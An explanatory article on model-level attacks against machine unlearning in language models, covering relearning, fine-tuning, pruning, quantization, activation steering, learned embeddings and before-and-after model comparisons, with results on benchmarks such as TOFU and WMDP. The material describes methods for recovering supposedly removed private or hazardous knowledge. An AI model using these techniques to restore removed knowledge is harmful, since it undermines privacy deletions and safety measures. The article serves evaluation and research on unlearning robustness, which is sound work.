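# Model-level attacks on machine unlearning: fine-tuning, relearning and other changes to a model that test whether it has forgotten

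## What does it mean for a model to unlearn something?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer holds some chosen part of what it learned, such as one person's records, the text of a novel, or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Privacy law drove early interest in the field. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, and this right arguably extends to models trained on that data. Concern about dangerous knowledge in large language models came later. In both cases, one of the more demanding ways to check whether unlearning worked is a model-level attack, which changes the model again after unlearning, for instance by training it a little further, to see whether the missing knowledge returns.

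A language model consists of numbers called weights, and many of the models that unlearning researchers use have seven or eight billion of them. Training runs text through the model and adjusts the weights so that each next token (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The prediction loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Pretraining repeats this process over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the same process with a smaller, chosen dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on, called an adapter, which can easily be removed. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), for example, trains an adapter for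 one epoch (one pass through the data) on the material to be removed, so that the unwanted behaviour is active during unlearning, and discards the adapter at the end.

Facts do not sit at addresses in the weights, so nobody can look one up and delete it. That is the whole difficulty.

### Retraining and its substitutes

The forget set is the data or knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model should keep performing as before. In principle, the best way to forget is to retrain the model from scratch on the retain set alone. This is called exact unlearning, but retraining a large model for every request is far too expensive.

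*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) calls a deletion exact if it produces the same model as retraining without the deleted data, certified if the two models are close in a precise statistical sense, and heuristic if it carries no guarantee. Exact deletion takes little compute for some models. The paper's models use image features that are fixed before any data arrive, followed by a linear layer. Fitting that layer requires only sums over the data, so deleting a record mostly means subtracting its contribution to those sums. This method matched a full retrain in all 2,400 deletion requests tested. With hand-designed features, though, the model reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes.

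Large language models have no such sums to subtract from, so developers use approximate unlearning instead. This is usually a short extra round of training that starts from the existing weights and is meant to produce a model close to the one retraining would have produced.

A model can unlearn the forget set and still answer some questions about it correctly. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to remove a hundred photographs of one person from a network that recognises ten celebrities. A network that had never trained on those photographs misclassified only 15.3% of them, because it had seen other pictures of the same face. A network that got all hundred wrong would therefore behave differently from one that had never trained on them, which could make the deleted photographs easier to identify.

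The target is harder to specify for hazardous knowledge, because developers rarely have a complete list of the documents the model learned it from, and they want to remove a whole subject using only a sample. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) offers a definition that needs no retrained model. It considers facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the other answer had been true, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. Formally, $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, which means that the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ share no information, so an attacker with full access to the weights can do no better than guess. This standard is strict, and nobody can compute it directly for a real model.

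### The objective and three kinds of forget loss

Most approximate methods for language models fit one template, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; \mathcal{D}_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; \mathcal{D}_r)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and the two datasets are the forget set and the retain set. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, by whatever measure the designer chose. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse on everything else. λ sets the relative weight of the two losses. Fan and colleagues sort twelve published methods into three families by their forget loss.

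Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. Gradient ascent is the plainest of them. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss on an example; gradient ascent raises it, in the hope of reversing the steps that taught the example. Unfortunately the prediction loss has no ceiling. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show with a simple classifier that an example which the model has already forgotten goes on pushing the weights at full strength, so the model can drift away at a steady rate for as long as the training lasts. In their language-model experiments general performance quickly fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, uses this forget loss:

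$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The prompt is x and the answer to forget is y. The fraction, r, is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original. It starts at 1 and shrinks as unlearning proceeds. The "1 +" inside the logarithm keeps the loss from falling below zero, so suppressing an answer further reduces the loss less and less. Each example's gradient is the one gradient ascent would use, multiplied by a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The weight falls sooner when β is larger. For an answer that has become a thousand times less likely, the weight is 0.002 at β = 1 and about 0.67 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes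 gradient ascent.

Representation misalignment works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. Its most widely used method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Fan and colleagues credit to Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. With its retain term the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_f}\,\big\|M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_r}\,\big\|M_\theta(x) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

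where M(x) stands for the activations at a chosen middle layer. The first term drags them, on forget-set text, towards a random vector **u** scaled up by a constant c, so the later layers receive something close to noise. On retain-set text the second term holds the activations where they were in a frozen copy of the original. (A variant of the method, CUT, aims at a computed "novice" direction instead of a random one. Li and colleagues found that updating three neighbouring layers was enough for it.)

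Rejection-based methods train the model to give a particular reply. The standard example, IDK, pairs each forget-set question with some version of "I do not know the answer" and applies the ordinary prediction loss to that reply. The forget loss does not include the old answer, so training may or may not remove it from the weights.

### Benchmarks

Researchers compare these methods on a handful of shared tests, and the tests differ in where the knowledge came from.

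*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 invented authors, using twenty questions and answers about each, written by the language model GPT-4. Since these people appear nowhere on the web, the experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Using invented authors makes it easy to train a true comparison model, which is fine-tuned on the other authors only. It also makes it possible to measure how removal affects the model's other knowledge. When Maini and colleagues combined gradient ascent on ten authors with normal training on the rest, answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors less so, and general knowledge hardly at all.

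MUSE, which has a news part and a books part, also begins by fine-tuning the model on the target text. Who's Harry Potter (Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, 2023) is both a benchmark and a method. It estimates how a model that had never been trained on the novels would continue a passage, then trains on those estimates. Fan and colleagues list it with TOFU and MUSE among the benchmarks that create their target by fine-tuning, but that description fits it less well, because a model trained on web text has already been trained on many mentions of Harry Potter.

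RWKU and WMDP skip the insertion step and target knowledge the model learned in pretraining. RWKU covers facts about real, well-documented people. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover topics close to dangerous knowledge, and the set excludes any that experts flagged as sensitive.

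The difference matters for attacks because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that inserted knowledge can make a method look more robust than it is. Sondej and colleagues leave out TOFU and MUSE for that reason. Fan and colleagues object that the initial fine-tuning already damages the model's general abilities. This makes it harder to interpret later measurements of utility, which is the unlearned model's performance on everything it was not meant to forget.

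### Scores

A WMDP question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. CUT did well by the benchmark's own standard. Li and colleagues used it to lower the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

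But the procedure extracts a letter from any model, including one that can no longer finish a sentence. Fan and colleagues therefore let the models answer freely and had a second model judge whether each reply implied the reference answer. Before unlearning, 70% of their Llama model's replies passed. After RMU 16% did, and after NPO 2%, although the two methods scored almost the same on multiple choice, at 27% and 28%. However, some of the NPO model's replies were strings of repeated junk, and its MMLU score had dropped to 46%, against 60% for RMU. A broken model can get the same score on a forget set as a model that has lost only the targeted knowledge, so a forget score needs a utility score beside it, preferably one that involves writing.

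ROUGE-L is an older and cruder way to grade free-form answers. The recall version that TOFU uses finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the reply and the reference, then divides its length by that of the reference. One TOFU reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A reply that copied the sentence but ended in "Romance" would be wrong and score 0.8. A correct reply in different words, such as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is historical fiction," would score about 0.5. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it was trained on the authors, so a model that knows nothing about them can still score well above zero.

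Extraction strength measures memorised wording. The tester gives the model a longer and longer opening of the answer it was meant to forget, until the model completes the rest word for word. The score is the fraction of the answer that the tester did not have to supply. If the first three words of a ten-word answer are enough, the score is 0.7.

Maini and colleagues add a comparison that is closer to the definition of exact unlearning. For each question the model should forget, they compute a truth ratio, the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased true one. They then test statistically whether the ratios from the unlearned model and the comparison model could have come from the same distribution. Even with only two authors to forget, the test distinguished the models produced by all four baseline methods from a model never trained on those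 authors.

### Low scores and relearning time

All of these scores depend on the model's output, which is easy to change without changing the internal representations behind it. Golatkar and colleagues included a trivial baseline called "hiding", which deletes the forgotten class from the last layer of an image classifier. Error on that class rises to 100%, exactly as it does in a network retrained without the class, but every earlier layer stays the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model that passes an output test, one can build another that also carries all the original model's features in a hidden layer. Weights of zero connect those features to the output, so the two models give identical outputs on every input and no score computed from outputs alone can distinguish them.

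Their construction is artificial and does not show that real unlearning methods behave this way, but it does show that a low forget score is not proof of removal. Examining a model's internals helps to a limited extent. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on their unlearned models, and the probes did little better than chance. Deeb and Roger reply that probes also fail on RMU models that still reveal the knowledge when given a well-made prompt, so a probe that finds nothing may just be too weak to detect it.

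Golatkar and colleagues instead fine-tuned each supposedly unlearned network on the forgotten images and counted the epochs until the loss reached a fixed threshold, which they called the re-learn time. Two of their baselines had done well on error, with 100% on a forgotten face after training with the gradient reversed and about 90% after training on random labels, but both networks relearned the face very quickly. Networks treated with the team's own methods, which add noise to weights that matter mainly for the forget set, took longer, closer to the time for a network that had never been trained on that person. These networks were somewhat less accurate on the faces they kept.

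Deeb and Roger count *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) among the other early papers that used the test. That paper's unlearning method, according to *MUBox* (2025), uses specially trained noise to damage the network's performance on one class, then repairs the network with a few epochs of training on the retain set. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) proposes a successor metric that tracks changes in the weights as well as in the predictions.

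The number of epochs a model takes to relearn something is hard to interpret without a baseline. Golatkar and colleagues had a network retrained without the class, so they knew how long it takes to learn the class from scratch. Large pretrained language models usually have no such baseline, which Deeb and Roger regard as the main weakness of relearning time. If an answer comes back after, say, fifty steps of training on the forget set, we can't tell from the step count whether the training uncovered the answer or taught it again.

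## What counts as a model-level attack?

There are several ways to change a model after unlearning. One is to train it further on the forget set, as Golatkar and colleagues did to measure re-learn time. People also fine-tune the model on harmless text, round its weights to save memory, delete some of those weights, or edit its activations while it runs. In the more familiar kind of attack, they leave the model unchanged and look for a better prompt.

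Some notation makes the difference exact. Let $\theta_u$ be the weights after unlearning, q an ordinary question, and a the answer that the model should no longer know. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the reply of a model with weights θ to the prompt x. An input-level attack keeps the weights fixed and searches over prompts:

$$\text{find } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ such that } f_{\theta_u}(x) \text{ reveals } a$$

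A model-level attack changes the model, then asks the ordinary question:

$$\text{find } \Delta \in \mathcal{B} \text{ such that } f_{\theta_u+\Delta}(q) \text{ reveals } a$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts the attacker may type, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of changes that fit the attack budget, meaning the data, training steps, compute and tuning the attack is allowed. An attacker can also leave the stored weights unchanged and alter the activations during the computation, so that later layers receive h + δ instead of h. When forgetting is undone by accident, Δ comes from ordinary use of the model rather than from a search.

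*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's invented authors. The prompt names one of his famous books, *Promise by the Seine*, and breaks off where the next title should come. The original model continued with *Le Petit Sultan*, and the unlearned model continued with "Tensor Law". An input-level attacker would leave the unlearned model unchanged and vary the prompt. For example, they might ask for the author's complete works, ask in French, or have a program search for a string of odd characters that makes the model answer. Hu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about *Promise by the Seine*, none of which mentioned *Le Petit Sultan*. When they repeated the original prompt, the model answered *Le Petit Sultan*.

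Both definitions need limits on the attacker. A prompt can contain the answer, and enough training on the answer would make almost any model give it. Δ could also be the difference between the original weights and the unlearned ones, which would restore the original model exactly. Hu and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who has the unlearned model but neither the original nor the whole forget set, and whose training data contains no direct answer to any test question.

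### Weights and activations

Researchers agree that fine-tuning is a model-level attack, but they disagree about what else counts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defines "model tampering" as changes to either weights or activations. It compares six such attacks with five that work through the prompt. Four of the six change weights, three through different kinds of fine-tuning and one through pruning, which sets some weights to zero. The other two disturb activations, one at the input and one in the hidden layers. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition, though its experiments test whether models refuse harmful requests rather than whether they have forgotten anything.

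Fan and colleagues define "model-level" attacks more narrowly, as those that change the model's weights, whether by relearning, out-of-domain fine-tuning, quantization or pruning. They list attacks on embeddings and hidden activations separately, as "representation-level".

One practical reason to count only weight changes as model-level attacks is that they last. Anyone can save the altered model, share it and run it with ordinary software, whereas someone who edits activations must do so every time the model runs.

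The algebra favours the broader one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the linear layers that make up much of a language model. Such a layer multiplies the incoming activations h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Fine-tuning changes W and sometimes b. Activation steering adds a chosen vector v, scaled by a strength m, to the layer's output:

$$h_{\text{next}} = Wh + b + mv$$

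If v is the same for every input, adding it here has the same effect as changing the bias from b to b + mv. The bias is one of the model's weights, so a fixed steering vector is equivalent to a small weight change that hasn't been saved to the model. Other steering methods remove a direction d from the activations. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the equivalent weight change for this case. Replacing the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that produces the activations with $W_{\text{out}} - dd^\top W_{\text{out}}$ removes the direction permanently.

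Xu and colleagues also compared weight changes, LoRA adapters and steering vectors at increasing strengths. All three produced similar curves, in which the model's tendency towards the target concept rose and then levelled off while its ability to produce coherent, relevant text declined. The researchers did not test unlearned models, but the results suggest that changing a model's weights and steering its activations have similar effects and similar drawbacks.

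The equivalence fails when the steering depends on the input, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out it can. Fine-tuning adds the same amount to the weights whatever the input. *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on unlearned models that computes a new vector for each question and adds it only while the model generates the first token of its answer. No single change to a bias would do that. The attack still fits the broader definition, because it changes the model's computation while the question stays ordinary. That definition is more useful for judging whether a model has forgotten, since knowledge that returns after an edit to the activations was no more forgotten than knowledge that returns after an edit to the weights.

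### Learned embeddings, examples in the prompt, and pairs of models

Learned input embeddings are harder to classify because they change the input and leave the weights alone, but computing them requires full access to the model. A model first looks up each token in a fixed table to get a vector, called its embedding. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) freeze the weights, append extra vectors to the question, and adjust those vectors by gradient descent until the model starts its reply in a chosen way. The vectors need not match any token in the table, so nobody could type them.

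*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the soft token attack as an extreme case of prompt tuning, a light form of fine-tuning that trains only some vectors added to the input. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language-model unlearning, makes the same comparison and treats fine-tuning after unlearning as a separate weakness. Che and colleagues count learned embeddings as tampering. That seems right because, although the attack looks like a prompt, it needs the same access as fine-tuning and sets numbers inside the model that no user could set by typing.

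Chen and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that the answer may come from the vectors rather than the model. They trained vectors for each known TOFU answer until the model produced it. A Llama-2 model that had never seen TOFU needed 3.07 extra vectors on average, a version trained on TOFU needed 2.95, and the unlearned versions needed 3.06 to 3.40. None of these differences was statistically significant. Ten vectors were enough to make the model produce more than 400 random characters, which it can hardly have learned. An attack this strong can't distinguish a model that still knows something from one that never knew it.

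The objection applies most directly when the attacker optimises towards the answer itself. On TOFU, Schwinn and colleagues instead optimise towards the opening "Sure, the answer is", which does not contain the answer, so the vectors cannot encode it from the target. Che and colleagues optimise each attack to work on any question, so that they can attribute a success to the model's own knowledge.

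Few-shot prompts, which place worked examples before the question, come close to the boundary from the other side. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the examples have the same effect as a particular change of weights. Take one block of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, in which an attention layer feeds into a layer with weight matrix W. Let A(x) be what attention passes on for the token x when the prompt has no examples, and δA what the examples add. Someone could delete the examples and get the same output by adding this to W:

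$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

Multiplying the change by A(x) gives W δA, which is exactly what was lost when the examples were removed. But the computer never carries out this update, and the stored model stays the same from one user to the next. The equivalent change also differs for each token. Few-shot prompts are therefore input-level. Hu and colleagues think related text in a prompt could conceivably revive forgotten facts much as fine-tuning on it does, but they did not test this.

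Attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning belong in neither category. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, assume an attacker who has both versions, or who saved the old one's token scores before the developer replaced it. For each possible next token they combine the probability p under the old model with the probability p′ under the new one:

$$\log q = \log p' + w\,(\log p - \log p')$$

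At w = 1, the combination is identical to the old model. Higher values exaggerate whatever the old model had and the new one lacks, and the experiments used 1.4 or 2.0, depending on the model. One test on the MUSE benchmark gave Llama-2-7B the first half of each deleted passage and measured how often it reproduced the rest exactly. The old model did so for 38.4% of passages, the new one for 1.3%, and the combination for 43.8%. With Phi-1.5, a smaller model, the rate was 10.1% for the old model and 22.4% for the combination.

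Wu and colleagues produced the new models in this experiment by exact unlearning, fine-tuning the pretrained model again without the forget set. The difference between the two releases leaks the information, and the attack does not show that the new models kept any of it. A developer could therefore have a serious privacy problem even if the new model had forgotten perfectly.

### Access and data

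A member of the public who can only send prompts to a chatbot and read its replies cannot carry out a model-level attack, but may still learn something about what the model was made to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker of this kind, with no access to the forget set, the original model, the unlearning code, the model's internals or its token probabilities. The attack fills question templates with names taken from retained data and looks for suspicious refusals. It found the forgotten name every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, though not their answers. A refusal can itself disclose information, such as a particular patient's connection with a particular treatment.

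A fine-tuning service gives more access. The customer uploads training data and uses the resulting model without holding the weights. Hu and colleagues treat this access as enough for their attack, and note that it also suits people who lack the hardware to train a large model themselves. The provider can still screen the data, adjust the training or repair the model afterwards, although Hossain and colleagues cite attacks that craft harmful training data to pass such screening. If the service offers only training, the customer can't use it to prune the model or edit its activations.

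Someone who holds the weights can do all of this, whether they downloaded them legitimately or got them from a leak. Either way, no provider oversees the training, and the only defences left are those already built into the weights.

The data an attack can use is a separate constraint. Fan and colleagues relearn on the forget set for 100 steps of four examples each. For out-of-domain fine-tuning, they run 250 steps of 32 examples each, on solving school mathematics problems, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-domain run processes twenty times as many examples (8,000 compared with 400), and none is meant to concern the forgotten subject. Attacks without fine-tuning may also need data. Che and colleagues used 64 held-out biology questions for theirs, including pruning.

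| Family | What changes | Access needed | Data needed | Training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | All weights, or a LoRA adapter | Weights or fine-tuning service | Some or all of the forget set, or closely related text | Yes |
| Benign relearning | All weights, or a LoRA adapter | Weights or fine-tuning service | Harmless related text without the answers | Yes |
| Out-of-domain fine-tuning | All weights, or a LoRA adapter | Weights or fine-tuning service | An unrelated task, such as school mathematics | Yes |
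| Quantization | Weights, rounded to a coarser grid | Weights | None for plain rounding | No |
| Pruning | Some weights, set to zero | Weights | Often a small sample, to choose which weights to remove | No |
| Activation steering | Hidden activations, while the model runs | Weights | Contrasting prompts, without the answers | No |
| Optimised activation changes | Hidden activations, while the model runs | Weights | Sample questions with answers | Only of the added change |
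| Learned input embeddings | Extra vectors at the input | Weights | Questions and a target reply | Only of the added vectors |

### Attackers, ordinary users and evaluators

The same fine-tuning run can be an attack, an accident or a test, and its purpose determines which result matters. A malicious user wants to recover the forgotten knowledge in a model that is still competent enough to be useful, so Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability. In their main comparison, they allow its score on MMLU-Pro, an academic exam, to fall by at most 10%.

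An ordinary user might bring back forgotten material without meaning to or noticing, for example by adapting an open model to mark arithmetic homework or quantizing it to fit on a laptop. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering. A test for it should use the settings a normal user would choose, while a test for malicious use should search for the most damaging settings. Fan and colleagues compare relearning to an adversary and out-of-domain fine-tuning to a change of circumstances. They argue that researchers should measure robustness to both, since a method may withstand one but not the other.

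Evaluators of an open model should try the attacks that the public will be able to try, but Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not involve tampering.

The case for tampering with a closed model is less obvious, because its users can't change the weights. Che and colleagues argue that prompt testing gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. There are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe, so a failed search leaves nearly all of them untried. They compare tampering tests to the engineering rule that a building must bear several times its expected load. A model that doesn't reveal supposedly forgotten knowledge even after tampering should be safer against prompts that nobody has thought of yet. This argument assumes that tampering results are related to how well a model resists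 prompt attacks, which Che and colleagues tested on 65 unlearned models. A failure under tampering may show that the knowledge is still in the model, but not that a customer could extract it through a chat window.

Deeb and Roger sort evaluations by the threat they address. Their classification, slightly condensed, runs as follows:

| Threat | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that need no knowledge of the forgotten information, such as jailbreaks and steering vectors | Accuracy on held-out facts after medium-scale retraining on other forgotten facts | Whether the information is still in the weights, where a medium-scale fine-tuning attack can recover it |
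| The same | Accuracy after a small-scale relearning attack | Whether the information is still in the weights, where a small-scale fine-tuning attack can recover it |
| The same | Success rate of a sample of such attacks | Whether some of these particular attacks work |
| Relearning with limited computing resources | Time or number of examples needed to relearn | Whether someone can cheaply make the model useful again at the forgotten task |
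| Regular use | Direct prompting | How often the model reveals the information unintentionally |

This groups steering vectors with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), although steering vectors change activations and jailbreaks change only the input text. Deeb and Roger distinguish attacks by what the attacker has to know. The table has no row for ordinary users who fine-tune or quantize a model, though Fan and colleagues' out-of-domain tests partly cover this case.

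Fine-tuning plays two different roles, depending on the threat. When the threat is relearning, fine-tuning is the attack itself. If an attacker can make the model useful again in an hour of training, it hardly matters whether the training uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. When the concern is jailbreaks and steering vectors, fine-tuning is a stand-in for attacks that nobody has had time to try or has invented yet. Those attacks supply no new facts, so the training data must not supply the answers either.

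## Does retraining uncover hidden knowledge or teach it again?

Relearning is the most direct way to test an unlearned model. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on some of the material it was meant to forget, then checks how much of that material it can produce.

The tester first chooses the training data, either the whole forget set or a sample of it, and then fine-tunes the model on it. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is too low may leave the knowledge hidden, and one that is too high may damage the model. Deeb and Roger therefore tried six learning rates, training for six epochs at each. They scored the model after every epoch and kept the best result. Finally, the tester compares the scores with those of the original model to see how much of the performance lost in unlearning has returned.

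An attacked model can also score well on a forgotten class without having recovered it. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" gets all the cats right. To prevent this, the relearning test in *UnAct* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, mixes retained images into the training data.

### Two ways to read the results

Researchers score a model as it relearns and summarize those scores in two ways. Some choose a target score and count the training steps needed to reach it, as in Golatkar and colleagues' re-learn time and a recent variant, Tran and Woo's convergence delay. Others fix the number of steps and measure how much knowledge the model has regained. *UNO* (2025), which tests image generators, sets the number at 50.

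The number of fine-tuning steps measures how much work an attack takes, but it depends on the learning rate, and a method can raise it without removing any knowledge. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make it hard to fine-tune the model on such text. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model that RepNoise's developers had treated, searching more widely than usual for good training settings, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. An evaluator who had tried only one or two settings could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

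Measuring recovered knowledge has a different weakness, because the result depends on each model's accuracy before the attack. Suppose one method lowers accuracy on the forget set from 70% to 30%, another lowers it to 50%, and relearning raises both to 60%. The first model has regained 30 points and the second only 10, even though their final accuracy is the same. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving each model after every epoch of unlearning, attacking every saved version, and comparing versions that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack.

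### When the training data contains the answers

If someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on the sentence "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975" and the model then gives the right year, neither the number of training steps nor the score shows whether it already knew the year. This makes some published results hard to interpret. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) fine-tuned unlearned models for one epoch on the TOFU forget set itself. The paper's main measure, for which higher is better, combines utility with two measures of forgetting. It fell by 69% on average for the paper's own method, also called BLADE, and by 61% for a rival method, PDU.

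It is unclear how much of that fall reflects knowledge that survived unlearning. Before the attack, the BLADE models scored between 0.80 and 0.85. Even models that had never trained on the forgotten authors scored only 0.66 to 0.70, because a wrong answer still shares some words with the right one. The BLADE models could therefore have lost about a fifth of their score without falling below models that had nothing to recover. They lost far more than that, but an epoch of training on the answers would lower any model's score, and the comparison with PDU does not show by how much.

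The result is still useful for the threat that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe, in which an attacker has the weights and the original forget data and does not care whether the model retained the answers or learned them again.

Researchers can limit new learning by training the model very briefly. Che and colleagues undid most of the unlearning methods they tested within 16 training steps. Researchers can also keep the answers out of the training data.

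### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger take the second approach. They start with facts that the model knows and that are independent, meaning nobody could work out one from the others. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and apply the unlearning method to both. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. They call this attack retraining on T, or RTT.

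Two of the facts are that Juan Carlos I became king in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Knowing the second does not help in guessing the first. But if unlearning has only given the model a general tendency to avoid correct dates, then retraining it on the dates of Pac-Man and several hundred other events should weaken that tendency for every date, including the year Juan Carlos became king. If unlearning has erased each date, retraining on the others should not bring that year back.

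The design gives a way to test their definition of removal, $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, under which the unlearned weights and the answer share no information. Accuracy on V can show that this quantity is above zero. Suppose each question has four equally likely options and the attacked model picks the right one with probability p. If T does not help, a standard result called Fano's inequality says that the unlearned weights held at least this many bits about each answer, on average:

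$$I \;\geq\; 2 - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

Here h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A complete answer contains two bits of information. The bound is zero at 25% accuracy, about 0.4 bits at 60%, and about 1.4 bits at 90%. High accuracy proves that the information was still there, but accuracy at the level of guessing shows only that this attack did not find it.

For this reason, Deeb and Roger define the developer's goal in terms of the best possible attack:

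$$U^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\; \max_{\text{Attack}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

In the formula, the developer applies an unlearning method U to the original weights θ to remove both T and V. The attacker then uses T to attack the unlearned model, and the score is the attacked model's accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. The attacker picks the attack that makes this score as high as possible, and the developer wants an unlearning method that keeps even that score low. RTT is only one attack, so its measured score is a lower limit on what a stronger attack could achieve.

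### The four datasets

Deeb and Roger built four sets of facts, each with five splits of 157 facts. They used four splits (628 facts) of each set as T and the fifth as V.

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Exam questions from subject groups with little overlap | Pretraining | Questions from other subject groups |
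| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Fine-tuning by the experimenters | Some of the MMLU subject groups |

The unlearning data consisted of plain statements, such as "In 1975, Juan Carlos I assumed the role of King of Spain," while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. A fact that has been removed should be gone in every format, so changing the format also checks whether a method has suppressed only one way of stating the fact.

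Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. RMU scrambles the model's activations on forget-set text. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The random-incorrect-answer method trains the model on false statements made from the wrong options. Deeb and Roger adjusted the strength of each method so that it lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

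They ran each test with two different choices of V and averaged the results. This gives 314 test questions in total, so the sampling error is at most about 5.5 percentage points either way.

### How much came back

RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forget set substantially, and random incorrect answer lowered it less. To measure what retraining brought back, Deeb and Roger calculate a recovery rate:

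$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions can improve its score too. Without this step, the unlearned model's score would include any gain from practice that the original never had.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of pretrained facts, so most of what the model seemed to have lost was still in its weights.

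A recovery rate of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, since a model that guesses still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 75%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 33%. Subtracting 25 percentage points from both the original and the retrained model's scores would lower the recovery rate from 88% to 82%. This correction is too small to change the conclusion, but it matters more when recovery rates are low.

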